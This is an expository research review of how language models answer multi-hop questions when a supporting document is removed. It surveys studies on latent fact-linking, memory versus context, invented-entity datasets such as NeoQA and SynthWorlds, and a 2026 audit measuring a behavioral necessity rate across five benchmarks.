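A model can also depend on the first document without being able to name the bridge entity. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave models two gold documents, sometimes in different languages. One question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. An English document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a French one says she was chief of protocol.

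The researchers first discarded every question that their models could answer with a gold document missing, so memory and simple shortcuts are unlikely explanations for correct answers to the remaining questions. They then asked Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the two sub-questions separately. The table shows the percentage of its correctly answered two-hop questions for which it failed the first sub-question but passed the second.

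| Language of the question | Both documents in that language | At least one document in another language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 12% |
| French | 19% | 23% |
| Russian | 12% | 15% |
| Arabic | 10% | 25% |
| Chinese | 16% | 33% |

To find out whether the model had used the first document in these cases, the researchers measured how much each document contributed to the answer. They removed one token at a time and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell. If Δ(*t*) is the fall after removing token *t*, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the two documents, the first document's share is

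share(*D*₁) = Σ Δ(*t*) over *D*₁ / [Σ Δ(*t*) over *D*₁ + Σ Δ(*t*) over *D*₂].

If the falls add up to 0.3 for the museum page and 0.6 for the biography, the museum page's share is one third. In the experiment, the first document's share was at least a third even when the model had failed the first sub-question. In most of these comparisons, that share was higher than when the model had answered everything correctly.

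Because this measure is a share, it doesn't indicate how large the total effect was, and removing single tokens can miss a fact that the document states twice. The first document might also help by making a topic more prominent, without the model working out who the actress was. But the researchers also added distractors to the questions where the model had failed a sub-question, and the scores fell further when the distractors covered a topic similar to the first document's. Together with the filtering, this is good evidence that the model was using the first document's content.

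Some failures may also come from mismatched names. Gemma sometimes answered Arabic, Chinese and Russian questions in the wrong language, and a correct name in the wrong script might not match the reference answer. This could explain part of the 33 percent for Chinese, but it could hardly explain the 7 percent for questions and documents entirely in English.

Failing a sub-question is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems. A model can also pass both sub-questions and still fail the two-hop question. Gemma had answered both sub-questions correctly in up to 18 percent of the cases where it got the two-hop question wrong.

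### Linking two facts from memory

In a removal test, a model that recalls the missing link has to do so before it can use the remaining document, often without writing anything down. Researchers have mostly studied how models link facts this way by testing them without any documents.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They tested three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in two steps:

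1. **Does the model think of the bridge entity?** They took the model's internal state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and calculated how strongly it favored the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They then compared this with a prompt about "Thriller", a song by someone else.
2. **Does the model use it?** They adjusted the internal state to favor Stevie Wonder slightly more. If the model was using his name, its answer should have moved closer to its answer for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

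In the first step, the right song strengthened the singer's name in 71 percent of cases for the smallest model and 78 percent for the largest, against 50 percent by chance. The song title alone might have this effect, so the researchers also kept the title and changed the relation, for example replacing Stevie Wonder's description with "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The original wording still strengthened the right name more in 63 percent of cases for the smallest model and 76 percent for the largest. The models were therefore responding to the whole description, and the largest did so more reliably.

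The second step, using the name, worked in 64 percent of cases for the smallest model and 61 percent for the largest, so the larger model was no better at it. Both steps succeeded together in at most 46 percent of cases for the smallest model, compared with 25 percent by chance. The results varied greatly by type of question. With the largest model, 12 of the 52 types showed strong evidence of both steps.

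These experiments did not require the model to answer correctly, and some of the questions might have had shortcuts. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *Hopping Too Late*. They discarded "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then studied questions that a model answered correctly and for which it could also supply the first fact, in this case that John Lennon performed "Imagine".

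To see what a model had computed by each layer, they copied its internal state into a different prompt, which led the model to name and describe whatever the state represented. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, they could read the bridge entity, such as "John Lennon", in 49 percent of correctly answered cases, first at layer 8 on average. They could read the final answer in 71 percent, first at layer 17 on average. The order was the same in all six models they tested, as we would expect if a model finds the bridge entity and then uses it.

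If the bridge entity appears too late, the later layers may lack the knowledge needed for the next hop. Biran and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong despite knowing both facts, copied its state from a later layer back into an earlier one, and let it continue. Depending on the model, this produced the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of the questions. A question counted as a success if any combination of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 combinations, so some successes may be luck.

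Removing the museum page could make a model fail even if it knows that Reiss founded the museum, because it may recall her name too late to use it. So if accuracy in the 2025 experiment drops on questions that rely on facts the model knows, this does not show that the model takes those facts from the page when the page is included.

### Longer chains and newer models

The hops seem to occur in order only for short questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied a similar method to questions with up to four hops. In Llama 3 8B, they could read the bridge entity of a two-hop question at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. For four-hop questions the order reversed: the first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.6 and the final answer at layer 4.2.

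Liu and colleagues suggest that the model first recalls many related facts at once, then selects among them. This would help explain why removing the first document hardly affected longer questions in 2025. If the words near the end of a question already lead the model to recall the answer, the start of the chain matters less. They also cite an earlier experiment by Yao and colleagues, in which models still answered certain multi-hop questions after losing the first-hop knowledge. However, even when researchers can read an answer in an early layer, the model may not have relied on it. The averages also include only cases where the researchers could read each name.

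Newer models are much better at linking facts without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and required them to answer immediately. Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5 percent of the time.

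| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no useful information but give the model more room to compute, and adding them raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46 to 60 percent. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning and had to work around it, so there is a small possibility that some answers involved hidden reasoning. No model did much better than chance on four hops.

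Recalling the facts seems harder than linking them. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question and tables, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two- and three-hop question and more than 75 percent of four-hop questions.

Whether a model can link facts silently also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without writing out the steps, the models could not link two invented facts, but they could sometimes link an invented fact to one learned before fine-tuning. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models trained from scratch scored 99 percent or more on one-hop questions about birth years, but most stayed close to random guessing on the simplest two-hop version. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and trained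 on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also included 500 tokens of background text.

These results suggest that a correct answer is more likely to come from recall in a leading model of late 2025 than in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from the 2025 experiment. They do not show how often either model uses recall when a shortcut is also available.

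### One fact from memory and one from the prompt

A model that recalls Reiss and then reads her biography combines its memory with a document. Documents can make a model less likely to use its memory, so this isn't necessarily easier than recalling both facts.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, first asked models about single facts, kept the facts the models knew, and then wrote a new fact that led to each known one. If a model knew that the earth is spherical, the prompt might state that "Z-man was born on earth" and ask for the shape of the planet where Z-man was born. The multiple-choice questions included "unknown" as an option.

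The table shows how often models chose "unknown" on questions about artificial organisms.

| Model | Neither fact in the prompt | New fact only | New fact only, with stronger instructions | Both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 66% | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 60% | 27% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 63% | 24% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 40% | 81% | 74% | 29% |

When the prompt contained only the new fact, every model still had enough information to answer because it knew the other one. Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-4o was instructed to combine the information in the prompt with its own knowledge, yet it chose "unknown" 60 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when the prompt contained both facts. Stronger instructions added that the information in the prompt was insufficient, which helped GPT-4o and Llama much more than Qwen.

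Huang and colleagues' instruction to use only the documents may have discouraged recall even more. The comparison isn't exact, because in the Z-man example the prompt supplies the first hop and the model recalls the last, whereas with the first document removed, the model must recall the first hop and read the last. The models are also from 2024, and only o1 was specially trained to reason at length.

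In a later paper, *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) asked models, including GPT-5 with its reasoning switched on, yes/no questions about causes. For example, the prompt says that excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables and asks whether excessive rain improves Timmy's health. The model has to supply the missing fact that vegetables are healthy. GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered 60 to 75 percent of such questions correctly. Guessing would score 50 percent, so we would expect these scores if the models knew the answer to between a fifth and a half of the questions and guessed the rest.

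When the new link contradicted what the models knew, their accuracy fell to about 50 percent. This setup is close to the direct test described at the start of this section. A model told to suppose that Paris is in Italy, then asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in, should answer "Italy" if it first recalls that the tower is in Paris. If it answers "France", it may have recalled the tower's country directly, or it may have recalled Paris but ignored the premise.

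Some of the causal questions are also debatable. In one prompt, the premise is that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. A model could follow the intended chain and still reasonably answer no. The low scores therefore don't prove that GPT-5 is bad at combining memory with a document, especially for simple facts such as a person's birthplace.

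### Asking the model where its answer came from

A researcher could ask the model whether it used the documents or its memory. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how models produce such reports. They tested four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on single facts such as the capital of France. The document gave the capital as Paris or Tokyo, or was irrelevant. After answering, the model had to attribute its answer to either "context" or "knowledge".

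As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a cache, which it uses to write later tokens. The researchers edited this cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source, without changing the words of the question or answer.

- **Changing the document:** They removed the document's part of the cache or replaced it with that of another document. None of the reports changed, even though the models could quote the replacement.
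- **Changing the stored question and answer:** They took a run in which the model had answered "Paris" with an irrelevant document and inserted the question-and-answer cache from a run with a supporting document. The report changed from "knowledge" to "context" every time. The reverse change also worked every time.

The models' reports therefore depended on information left over from answering, not on rereading the document. This makes the reports more interesting as evidence than a guess made afterward. The same information also seems to affect the answer. When the document contradicted the model's memory, adjusting the stored values while the model was answering switched its answer from one source to the other in 51 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the model and the direction of the switch.

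But the experiment does not show that the reports are accurate. The researchers kept only runs in which the answer and report matched what they expected. They counted "context" as the expected report whenever a document correctly named Paris, although the model could have answered from memory. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that the stored information might reflect whether a relevant document was available rather than whether the model used it.

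That uncertainty is a serious problem for the museum question because Reiss's biography is relevant and contains the answer. A model might report "context" whether it recalled that she founded the museum or just picked the only birthplace. With only two labels, the model also can't report that it got one fact from each source.

### When the reasoning names the bridge entity

Each kind of evidence makes some explanations of a surviving correct answer more likely, but leaves others open.

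| Evidence | What it adds to the removal result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes the first-hop probe | It could have recalled the link | Whether it did so while answering |
| The model fails the probe | A shortcut, duplicate fact or recalled answer becomes more likely | Whether it could use a fact that it failed to state |
| Researchers find the bridge entity in its internal state | The model represented the right person | Whether the name came from memory or the biography, and whether later layers used it |
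| The answer changes when researchers change the bridge entity | The answer depended on that entity | Whether it does so without the intervention |
| The model reports using its memory | Its stored state resembles that of a model answering from memory | Whether the report is accurate for a mixed chain |

A model's written reasoning may not show whether it recalled the missing link or skipped it. Suppose the museum page is missing and the model writes, "The museum's founder was Hanna Reiss, who was born in Trieste." The model may have recalled the founder's name and then found her birthplace in the biography. But because the biography also names Reiss, the model could also have chosen the only birthplace in the documents, noticed whose it was, and then described her as the founder because the question required one.

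The written reasoning would be stronger evidence if it included a fact about the museum that the remaining documents do not mention, such as its opening in 1911. That would suggest that the model remembered the museum, although it might still have chosen the answer by a shortcut. Afendulev and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a model's explanation does not necessarily reveal how it reached its answer.

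Reasoning that never mentions Reiss also doesn't show whether the model recalled the link or skipped it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60 percent on two-hop questions, which suggests that a capable model can often use a bridge entity without writing its name.

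## Fictional worlds, where memory cannot fill the gap

An experimenter can rule out recall without looking inside the model by asking about people and places that don't exist. Suppose the museum question becomes "What is the birthplace of the founder of the Orvane Museum?" and, according to the documents, Tilda Marrec founded the museum and was born in Port Selwen. No model can have learned these facts in training, so one that still answers "Port Selwen" without the document about the museum must have used a shortcut or a duplicate fact, or guessed.

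Invented material also avoids the dispute over whether a model should fill a gap from memory and say so, or decline to answer. The model has no memory of invented facts, so it should decline under either view.

### An invented news story

For *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 15 news stories, each a timeline of ten events. For each event, GPT-4o wrote an outline of 20 to 30 single-sentence facts and updated a record of every person, company and place. In one timeline, a dessert restaurant called Amber Glaze Delights opens in the city of Alveris, a food blogger named Selvia Renek questions where it gets its ingredients, and a local committee responds with an ethical certification program.

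The researchers' program looks up every name in Wikipedia and prompts for a new one if it finds a match. GPT-4o might still retell a real scandal with the names changed, so before each new event it generates three continuations that cannot all happen, and the program picks one at random. This makes the story less likely to follow real events.

GPT-4o then writes 12 articles about each event in four editorial styles, each covering only some of the facts. The researchers have a list of the facts each article should contain, so they can choose articles that include or omit a particular fact.

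One multi-hop question asks what the author of an investigative piece linked to the hashtag #SourcingScandal questioned about the certification program. The first hop is that Renek wrote the piece, and the last is that she questioned whether the program was robust enough to address systemic problems. The model chooses among the right answer, five wrong ones and "unanswerable".

### Checking that the fact is gone

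Glockner and colleagues withhold a fact by removing every article that contains it. Removing one article would rarely be enough, since a question with complete evidence comes with 83 articles on average, about eight of them relevant.

They also check the articles with T5, a language model trained to classify whether one text supports another. When an article was supposed to contain a fact, T5 found it in 98.1 percent of cases. When an article was supposed to omit a fact, T5 classified the fact as unsupported in 92.2 percent of cases and as supported in 0.5 percent, and gave no usable result in the rest. An article can stay in a context with missing evidence only if the withheld fact is not on its list and T5 also classifies that fact as unsupported by the article.

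This method removes information more carefully than Huang and colleagues' experiment, which took out one document per question. But T5 compares one article with one fact at a time, so it could miss a link that appears only when several articles are combined. Human annotators agreed with the dataset's answer on all 100 multi-hop questions they checked, but they saw the complete evidence, so their check did not test whether the withheld fact was fully removed.

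The researchers also discarded 30 percent of the multi-hop questions because GPT-4o could not answer them from the facts chosen for them. They checked whether GPT-4o could answer with a fact missing, but only on a separate set of questions about lengths of time. The dataset could therefore still contain multi-hop questions that a model can answer from the last hop alone.

### Scores without the bridge

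The table shows how often models answered multi-hop questions correctly when given all the evidence, and how often they chose "unanswerable" when a necessary fact was missing. Random choice would score 14.3 percent on either measure.

| Model | Correct with all evidence | Declined with a fact missing |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 79.8% | 3.1% |
| Phi-3 medium | 79.7% | 16.6% |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 82.9% | 16.5% |
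| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.5% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.4% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (smaller sample) | 88% | 25.3% |

The last column combines cases where the answer was missing, the bridge was missing, or both were. Models did worst when only the bridge was missing, as in the museum question without the museum page. In that case, 70 to 91 percent of the Phi and Qwen models' errors came from choosing the answer that would have been right with all the evidence. When the answer itself was missing, most errors came from choosing one of the five wrong options.

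These are shares of errors, not of all responses, but they give a rough lower limit on how often the models still gave the original answer. Qwen2.5 32B failed to decline in 58.3 percent of all cases with a missing fact. If it failed at least as often when only the bridge was missing, and 88.4 percent of those errors were the original answer, it gave that answer at least 52 percent of the time (0.583 × 0.884). The same calculation gives lower limits of 50 to 78 percent for the Phi and Qwen models. Even without any memory of the events, these models seem to have kept most of their accuracy.

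Glockner and colleagues call these answers shortcut reasoning, but some may be sensible guesses. In the question about Renek, one remaining article describes her as a food critic and blogger and reports her doubts about the certification program. Another reports that Mariel Drentoff, who runs a catering business, objected to the program's cost for small vendors. Both objections are among the answer options, but Renek's work makes her the more likely author of an investigative piece. A model that picks her objection for this reason has used the description of the bridge entity, although it can't be sure that she is the right person.

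The answer options may also help. When the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo four options and no articles, it answered 53.6 percent of multi-hop questions correctly, against 25 percent by chance. We would expect that score if it worked out about 38 percent of the answers and guessed the rest (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.54). The researchers found no obvious giveaways, but they suspect that GPT-4o, which wrote the questions and options, left patterns that a related model can detect. The effect may be smaller for Phi and Qwen, but we can't subtract it from their results without knowing how they score without the articles.

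Adding irrelevant articles made models decline less often. Given only the articles needed for the question, except the withheld one, Qwen2.5 14B mostly declined. With 80 irrelevant articles added, it usually answered as if the withheld article were still there. The extra articles apparently make the gap harder to notice, although they should also make a shortcut harder because they contain more possible answers.

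### The same facts under two sets of names

NeoQA has no version with real people, so it can't measure how much memory would have helped. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) has two matching collections of about 6,300 documents each, one with real names and one with invented ones.

They took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata and renamed the people, places and organizations in them. A city's new name still sounds like a city's, and related names still match. Vancouver becomes Metronis, so George Vancouver, after whom the city is named, becomes Altheon Metronis. They also shifted all dates by 39 years, which preserves their order and the time between them.

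GPT-5 mini wrote the invented version first, because it had no remembered facts about an invented city to add. It then replaced the invented names with the real ones. The two collections therefore have nearly identical sentences and the same 1,200 multi-hop questions, apart from the names. For example, "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" becomes a question about Derek Veylan in the invented version.

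The knowledge advantage gap, KA, is the difference between a model's scores on the two versions:

KA = *P*_R − *P*_S

Here *P*_R is the score with real names and *P*_S is the score with invented names. The table gives both as F1 scores, followed by the gap between them.

| Setting | GPT-5 mini | Gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 21.6 / 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 / 0.6 | 18.8 |
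| One search | 49.8 / 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 / 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Repeated searches while reasoning | 54.3 / 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 / 38.3 | 8.5 |
| Reading, with all gold documents | 88.1 / 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 / 80.3 | −4.9 |

The closed-book scores show that the renaming worked. Answering from memory alone, the four models tested scored around 20 with real names and below 2 with invented ones.

In the reading setting, the model receives all the gold documents plus enough distractors to make ten. All four models scored 2 to 10 points higher with invented names than with real ones, and Gu and colleagues suggest that memories of the real people interfered. The models therefore did not need memory when they had all the gold documents. However, this setting rules out memory without removing any of those documents. GPT-5 mini's score of 90.1 with invented names can't come from recalled facts, but some of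 it could still come from shortcuts.

The search settings are closer to a removal test, because the search often misses a gold document. A single search found 56 percent of the gold documents with real names and 45 percent with invented ones, and Gu and colleagues see this difference as a main cause of the gap in scores. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because when Gemini searched repeatedly, it found nearly the same share in both versions (60.6 and 57.5 percent) but still scored 8.5 points higher with real names. When it had the complete documents, it scored 4.9 points lower with real names. Real names seem to help most when documents are missing, as we would expect if models use memory to supply the missing facts.

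### Combining invented names with a missing document

To measure this directly, an experimenter could ask each question four times, with real and invented names, and with and without the first document. Suppose the accuracies were:

| | All documents | First document missing |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | 85% | 60% |
| Invented names | 85% | 35% |

Memory can't explain the 35 percent, so it must come from shortcuts, duplicate facts and luck. The other 25 points with real names come from memory. If the two versions also differ when all the documents are present, the experimenter should subtract that difference:

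Contribution of memory = (*R*₋ − *S*₋) − (*R*₊ − *S*₊)

*R* and *S* are the accuracies with real and invented names. The signs show whether the first document is present (+) or missing (−). The second bracket corrects for names that make the text easier or harder to read. The calculation assumes that shortcuts work equally well with both sets of names, which is more plausible when the sentences are otherwise identical. The SynthWorlds documents would suit this design because the experimenter would only have to remove one gold document from each reading context.

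The 25 points would still include both cases where the model recalls the link and cases where it recalls the answer. To separate them, the experimenter could keep the real museum and founder but change her birthplace in the biography from Trieste to Graz. Without the museum page, a model that recalls only the link should read the biography and answer "Graz", while one that recalls the whole answer should say "Trieste". A model that uses a shortcut would also answer "Graz", but the fully invented version gives an estimate of how often that happens.

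But mixing real and invented facts can also cause errors. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced a growing share of the names and numbers in Wikipedia texts. The models' accuracy fell until about half had been replaced, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. They attribute the dip partly to conflicts between the text and what the models knew about the remaining real names.

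### Tests from 2026

Several tests from 2026 combine invented names with missing evidence, but none isolates the effect of a missing first document. Tao and colleagues rename entities and remove one piece of evidence at a time, but they also add misleading evidence that points to other answers, so their results don't measure the effect of new names alone. For *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 questions about fictional companies and people and repeated them with every relevant document removed, which takes away the last hop as well as the first.

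*MemGym* (2026) tests whether agents retain information over a long task. In an early trial with real names and numbers, agents scored 0.70 to 0.85 out of 1 without their stored notes, because the model already knew the answers. After the developers switched to invented names and numbers and fixed other parts of the test, the score without notes fell to 0.113. The other fixes may account for some of the drop, but the early trial measured what the model knew more than what the agent had retained.

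Tighidet and colleagues come closest to the four-way comparison, though they use single texts instead of chains of documents. They wrote 1,200 questions about 100 Wikipedia introductions and made ten invented versions of each text. Some questions ask for information that the text doesn't contain, so the model should decline to answer. If models answered these questions mainly from memory, they should have declined more often with invented names. Instead, the nine models' scores on the questions that required reasoning changed in no consistent direction, ranging from a 5.5-point fall to a 4.2-point rise.

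All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the invented versions of reasoning questions whose answers changed along with the names and numbers. This is the opposite of the SynthWorlds reading result, possibly because Tighidet and colleagues also replaced numbers, while Gu and colleagues left out figures such as populations and moved every date by the same amount. Models may also have done better on the real versions because they already knew the answers. When the answer was the same in both versions, the changes were smaller, from a 6.0-point fall to a 1.5-point rise, and most were not statistically significant. Whatever the reason, new names can change a score even when no document is missing, so the comparison with all documents is necessary.

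Tighidet and colleagues argue that models were not simply recalling answers, because only 1 to 3 percent of their wrong answers to the invented reasoning questions matched the real-world answer. But invented names are unlikely to cue the real answer, so the result is weak evidence of how often models recall answers when the names are real.

### The case for and against invented material

The main advantage of fictional material is that the experimenter doesn't have to estimate what each model knows. Those estimates can be wrong, because probes can miss facts and closed-book scores change with the prompt. Questions about the real world also become less useful as newer models learn the answers, as happened with MuSiQue. Models can memorize a published fictional dataset too, but replacing it is cheap. Gu and colleagues spent $372 on model use to build theirs and can generate another with different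 names.

Invented names can still carry information. Gu and colleagues warn that changing Tokyo to "Torioka" would still suggest Japan. Similarly, a German-sounding name like Hanna Reiss makes Trieste a better guess than Osaka or Lima. Matching names give another clue, because a reader can guess that Metronis is named after Altheon Metronis without the document that says so. The real names give the same clue, so it would raise accuracy after the removal in both versions but shouldn't affect the knowledge advantage gap much.

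A model might also recognize a renamed page's real subject from the facts on the page. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues told GPT-5 mini that the names were false, asked it to identify each page's real subject, and removed the pages whose subjects it identified. The near-zero closed-book scores don't test for this kind of recognition, because those questions came without documents. A stronger model, or one that reads several connected pages together, might still recognize some subjects.

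Generated text may also be easier or stranger than ordinary writing. Glockner and colleagues did not test how natural their articles sound. They also kept only questions that GPT-4o could answer from the chosen facts, which removes faulty questions but probably some hard ones too.

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether skills learned in a fictional world carry over to real questions. The researchers trained small models to search for answers about fictional families and friends, such as the sister of a friend of Alice's parent. Simple rules generated all the articles and questions. After this training, Qwen2.5-3B's F1 rose from 40.1 to 60.9 on HotpotQA and from 21.9 to 39.4 on MuSiQue. Its knowledge advantage gap on SynthWorlds fell from 8 points to zero, whereas training on the same number of real questions widened it to 11. But for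 Phi-4-mini, the scores imply that the gap grew slightly after the fictional training, from 7.0 to 8.4 points.

Agents trained on fictional worlds can also learn shortcuts. When Kabra and colleagues added details such as hobbies to the training questions, agents learned to paste the whole question into the search and find the right document by its unusual details. They stopped breaking questions into steps and did worse on real questions than agents trained without the added details.

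These experiments show that training can transfer, but not that a model's survival rate in a fictional world predicts its survival rate on real questions. The two rates should differ for a model that knows many of the missing real-world facts. It might fail without the page about the fictional Orvane Museum but still answer correctly without the page about the Louvre.

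## The 2026 audit of current models, and questions rebuilt to need every hop

Invented names stop a model from supplying a missing fact from memory, but the model can still pick the only plausible answer left in the documents. Tao and colleagues, from Tencent and Peking University, tried to prevent both. They first measured how often three 2026 models needed the gold documents to answer questions in existing datasets, then rebuilt some of the questions so that a model should fail if any gold document was missing.

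The three models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. All are far more capable than the small Qwen model in the 2025 experiment, though not the strongest available. The prompt instructed them to answer from the passages and write only the answer, and it did not mention declining to answer. Another language model graded the answers and counted refusals as wrong.

### The behavioral necessity rate

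The researchers' main measure is the behavioral necessity rate, or BNR. It starts from the questions that a model answers correctly with all the documents, and records how often removing one gold support makes the answer wrong:

BNR = (1 / |*I*|) × Σ*ᵢ* [ (1 / |*H*ᵢ|) × Σ*ₕ* (1 − *D*ᵢₕ) ]

Here *I* is the set of questions answered correctly with all documents, and *H*ᵢ is the set of gold supports for question *i*. *D*ᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers question *i* correctly without support *h*, and 0 otherwise.

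Suppose a model answers these three questions correctly with all the documents:

| Question | Gold documents | Removals that make the answer wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of the founder of the Aldern Museum | 2 | 1 (the biography) | 1/2 |
| Another two-hop question | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A four-hop question | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The BNR is the average of the last column, or 50 percent. Only three of the eight removals (37.5 percent) hurt the answer, but BNR weights every question equally so that long chains don't dominate the result. It excludes questions that the model got wrong before any removal.

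The survival rate, averaged over all the gold supports, is 100 percent minus the BNR. This average doesn't show which document mattered. In the museum example, the model scored 1/2 because it needed the biography but not the museum page. A model that needed only the museum page would get the same score. Tao and colleagues give no separate figures for the first hop in the paper or its appendices.

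### Five benchmarks

The audit covered 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. It also included 300 from each of two datasets whose creators had added false chains of evidence to mislead models. For one of these, FalseCoTQA (2025), the audit used a part based on MuSiQue.

The other, from *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024), builds on HotpotQA. One question is how many people fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a hockey team, played their home games. The real documents name the Androscoggin Bank Colisée and give its capacity. The researchers changed "home" to "playoff" and had GPT-4 write two more paragraphs, which place the team's playoff games in the Maple Leaf Arena and give that arena 4,500 seats, so a reader has to notice that the question is about home games.

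The table gives averages for the three models, in percent. In the control deletion, the researchers removed unneeded text of about the same length.

| Benchmark | All documents | Control deletion | One gold support removed | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 | 43.5 |
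| Plausible Distractors | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 | 48.9 |

On the three standard datasets, 73 to 83 percent of correct answers stayed correct when a gold support was removed. The models differed little, with BNRs on MuSiQue ranging from 25.2 percent for Gemini to 28.9 percent for DeepSeek. The control deletions barely changed accuracy, so the errors that did appear came from the missing evidence and not from the shorter context.

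The researchers removed a whole gold paragraph for MuSiQue, but only the supporting sentences in the gold paragraph for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The remaining sentences could still contain clues to the missing fact, which may be one reason the BNR is lower on those two datasets.

### What the averages imply about the first document

The audit does not report first-hop figures, but its HotpotQA result limits what they could be. Each HotpotQA question has two gold paragraphs, so a BNR of 16.6 percent means that the failure rates for the two removals add up to 33.2 percent. Even if every failure came from removing the first paragraph, about 67 percent of correct answers would have survived that removal. Removing the last paragraph is likely to do at least as much harm, since it contains the answer. If so, at least 83 percent would have survived removal of the first. These figures include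 comparison questions, which have no first hop.

The same limit applies to the last paragraph, where it is more surprising. Models still gave at least two thirds of their correct answers after the sentences stating the answer were removed. The usual shortcut of reading the answer off the passage can't explain these cases. Some are guesses between two options, and others probably come from duplicate facts or leftover sentences. But many are likely answered from memory, since GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could already answer between 41 and 69 percent of HotpotQA questions without documents, depending on the test.

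The MuSiQue results support the same conclusion. Of the 790 questions, 430 have two hops, 244 have three and 116 have four. If removing the last document always made the answer wrong and removing any other never did, the BNR would be about 41 percent. It was 27.4 percent, so at least about a third of correct answers must have stayed correct without the last document. The audit did not include a closed-book run to confirm how many of these answers the models could have given without any documents.

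A smaller experiment in *CUE-R* found larger effects. GPT-5.2 answered 69 of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly with five retrieved passages and 48 after losing one of them. Qwen-3 8B fell from 58.5 to 28.5 percent on 200 questions, not far above the 22 percent it scored without any passages. *CUE-R* removed a gold passage that the model had listed as used, if there was one, whereas Tao and colleagues removed each support in turn. It also removed the whole passage. When asked about the population of the county around a Kansas fishing lake, the model answered "Unknown" once the county's page was missing. The stricter prompt in the 2026 audit gave models less freedom to reply that way.

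### False chains and the pull of a wrong answer

The false chains roughly doubled the BNR or more, and they had this effect once part of the true chain was missing. They no longer confuse models that have all the evidence. In 2024, two or four false paragraphs per question cut GPT-3.5's score from 77.2 to 52.7 F1, and four cut GPT-4's by 14 points. The 2026 models answered 87.8 percent of the audited questions correctly with the false paragraphs present, which is higher than their score on the ordinary HotpotQA sample.

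Without the document about the team's home games, the context still gives the capacity of the Colisée, but only the Maple Leaf Arena has a complete chain linking the Maineiacs to a number of seats. A model that used to answer with the only capacity figure in the documents now has two to choose from. A model that has memorized where the team played also has both figures, and may follow the complete chain instead of its memory. Memory or a shortcut may therefore have been available even for some of the answers counted in the BNR of 48.9 percent.

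The FalseCoTQA result is less certain, because the control deletions also lowered accuracy there, by 4 points on average and 7 for DeepSeek. Some of its 43.5 percent may reflect answers that were already unstable.

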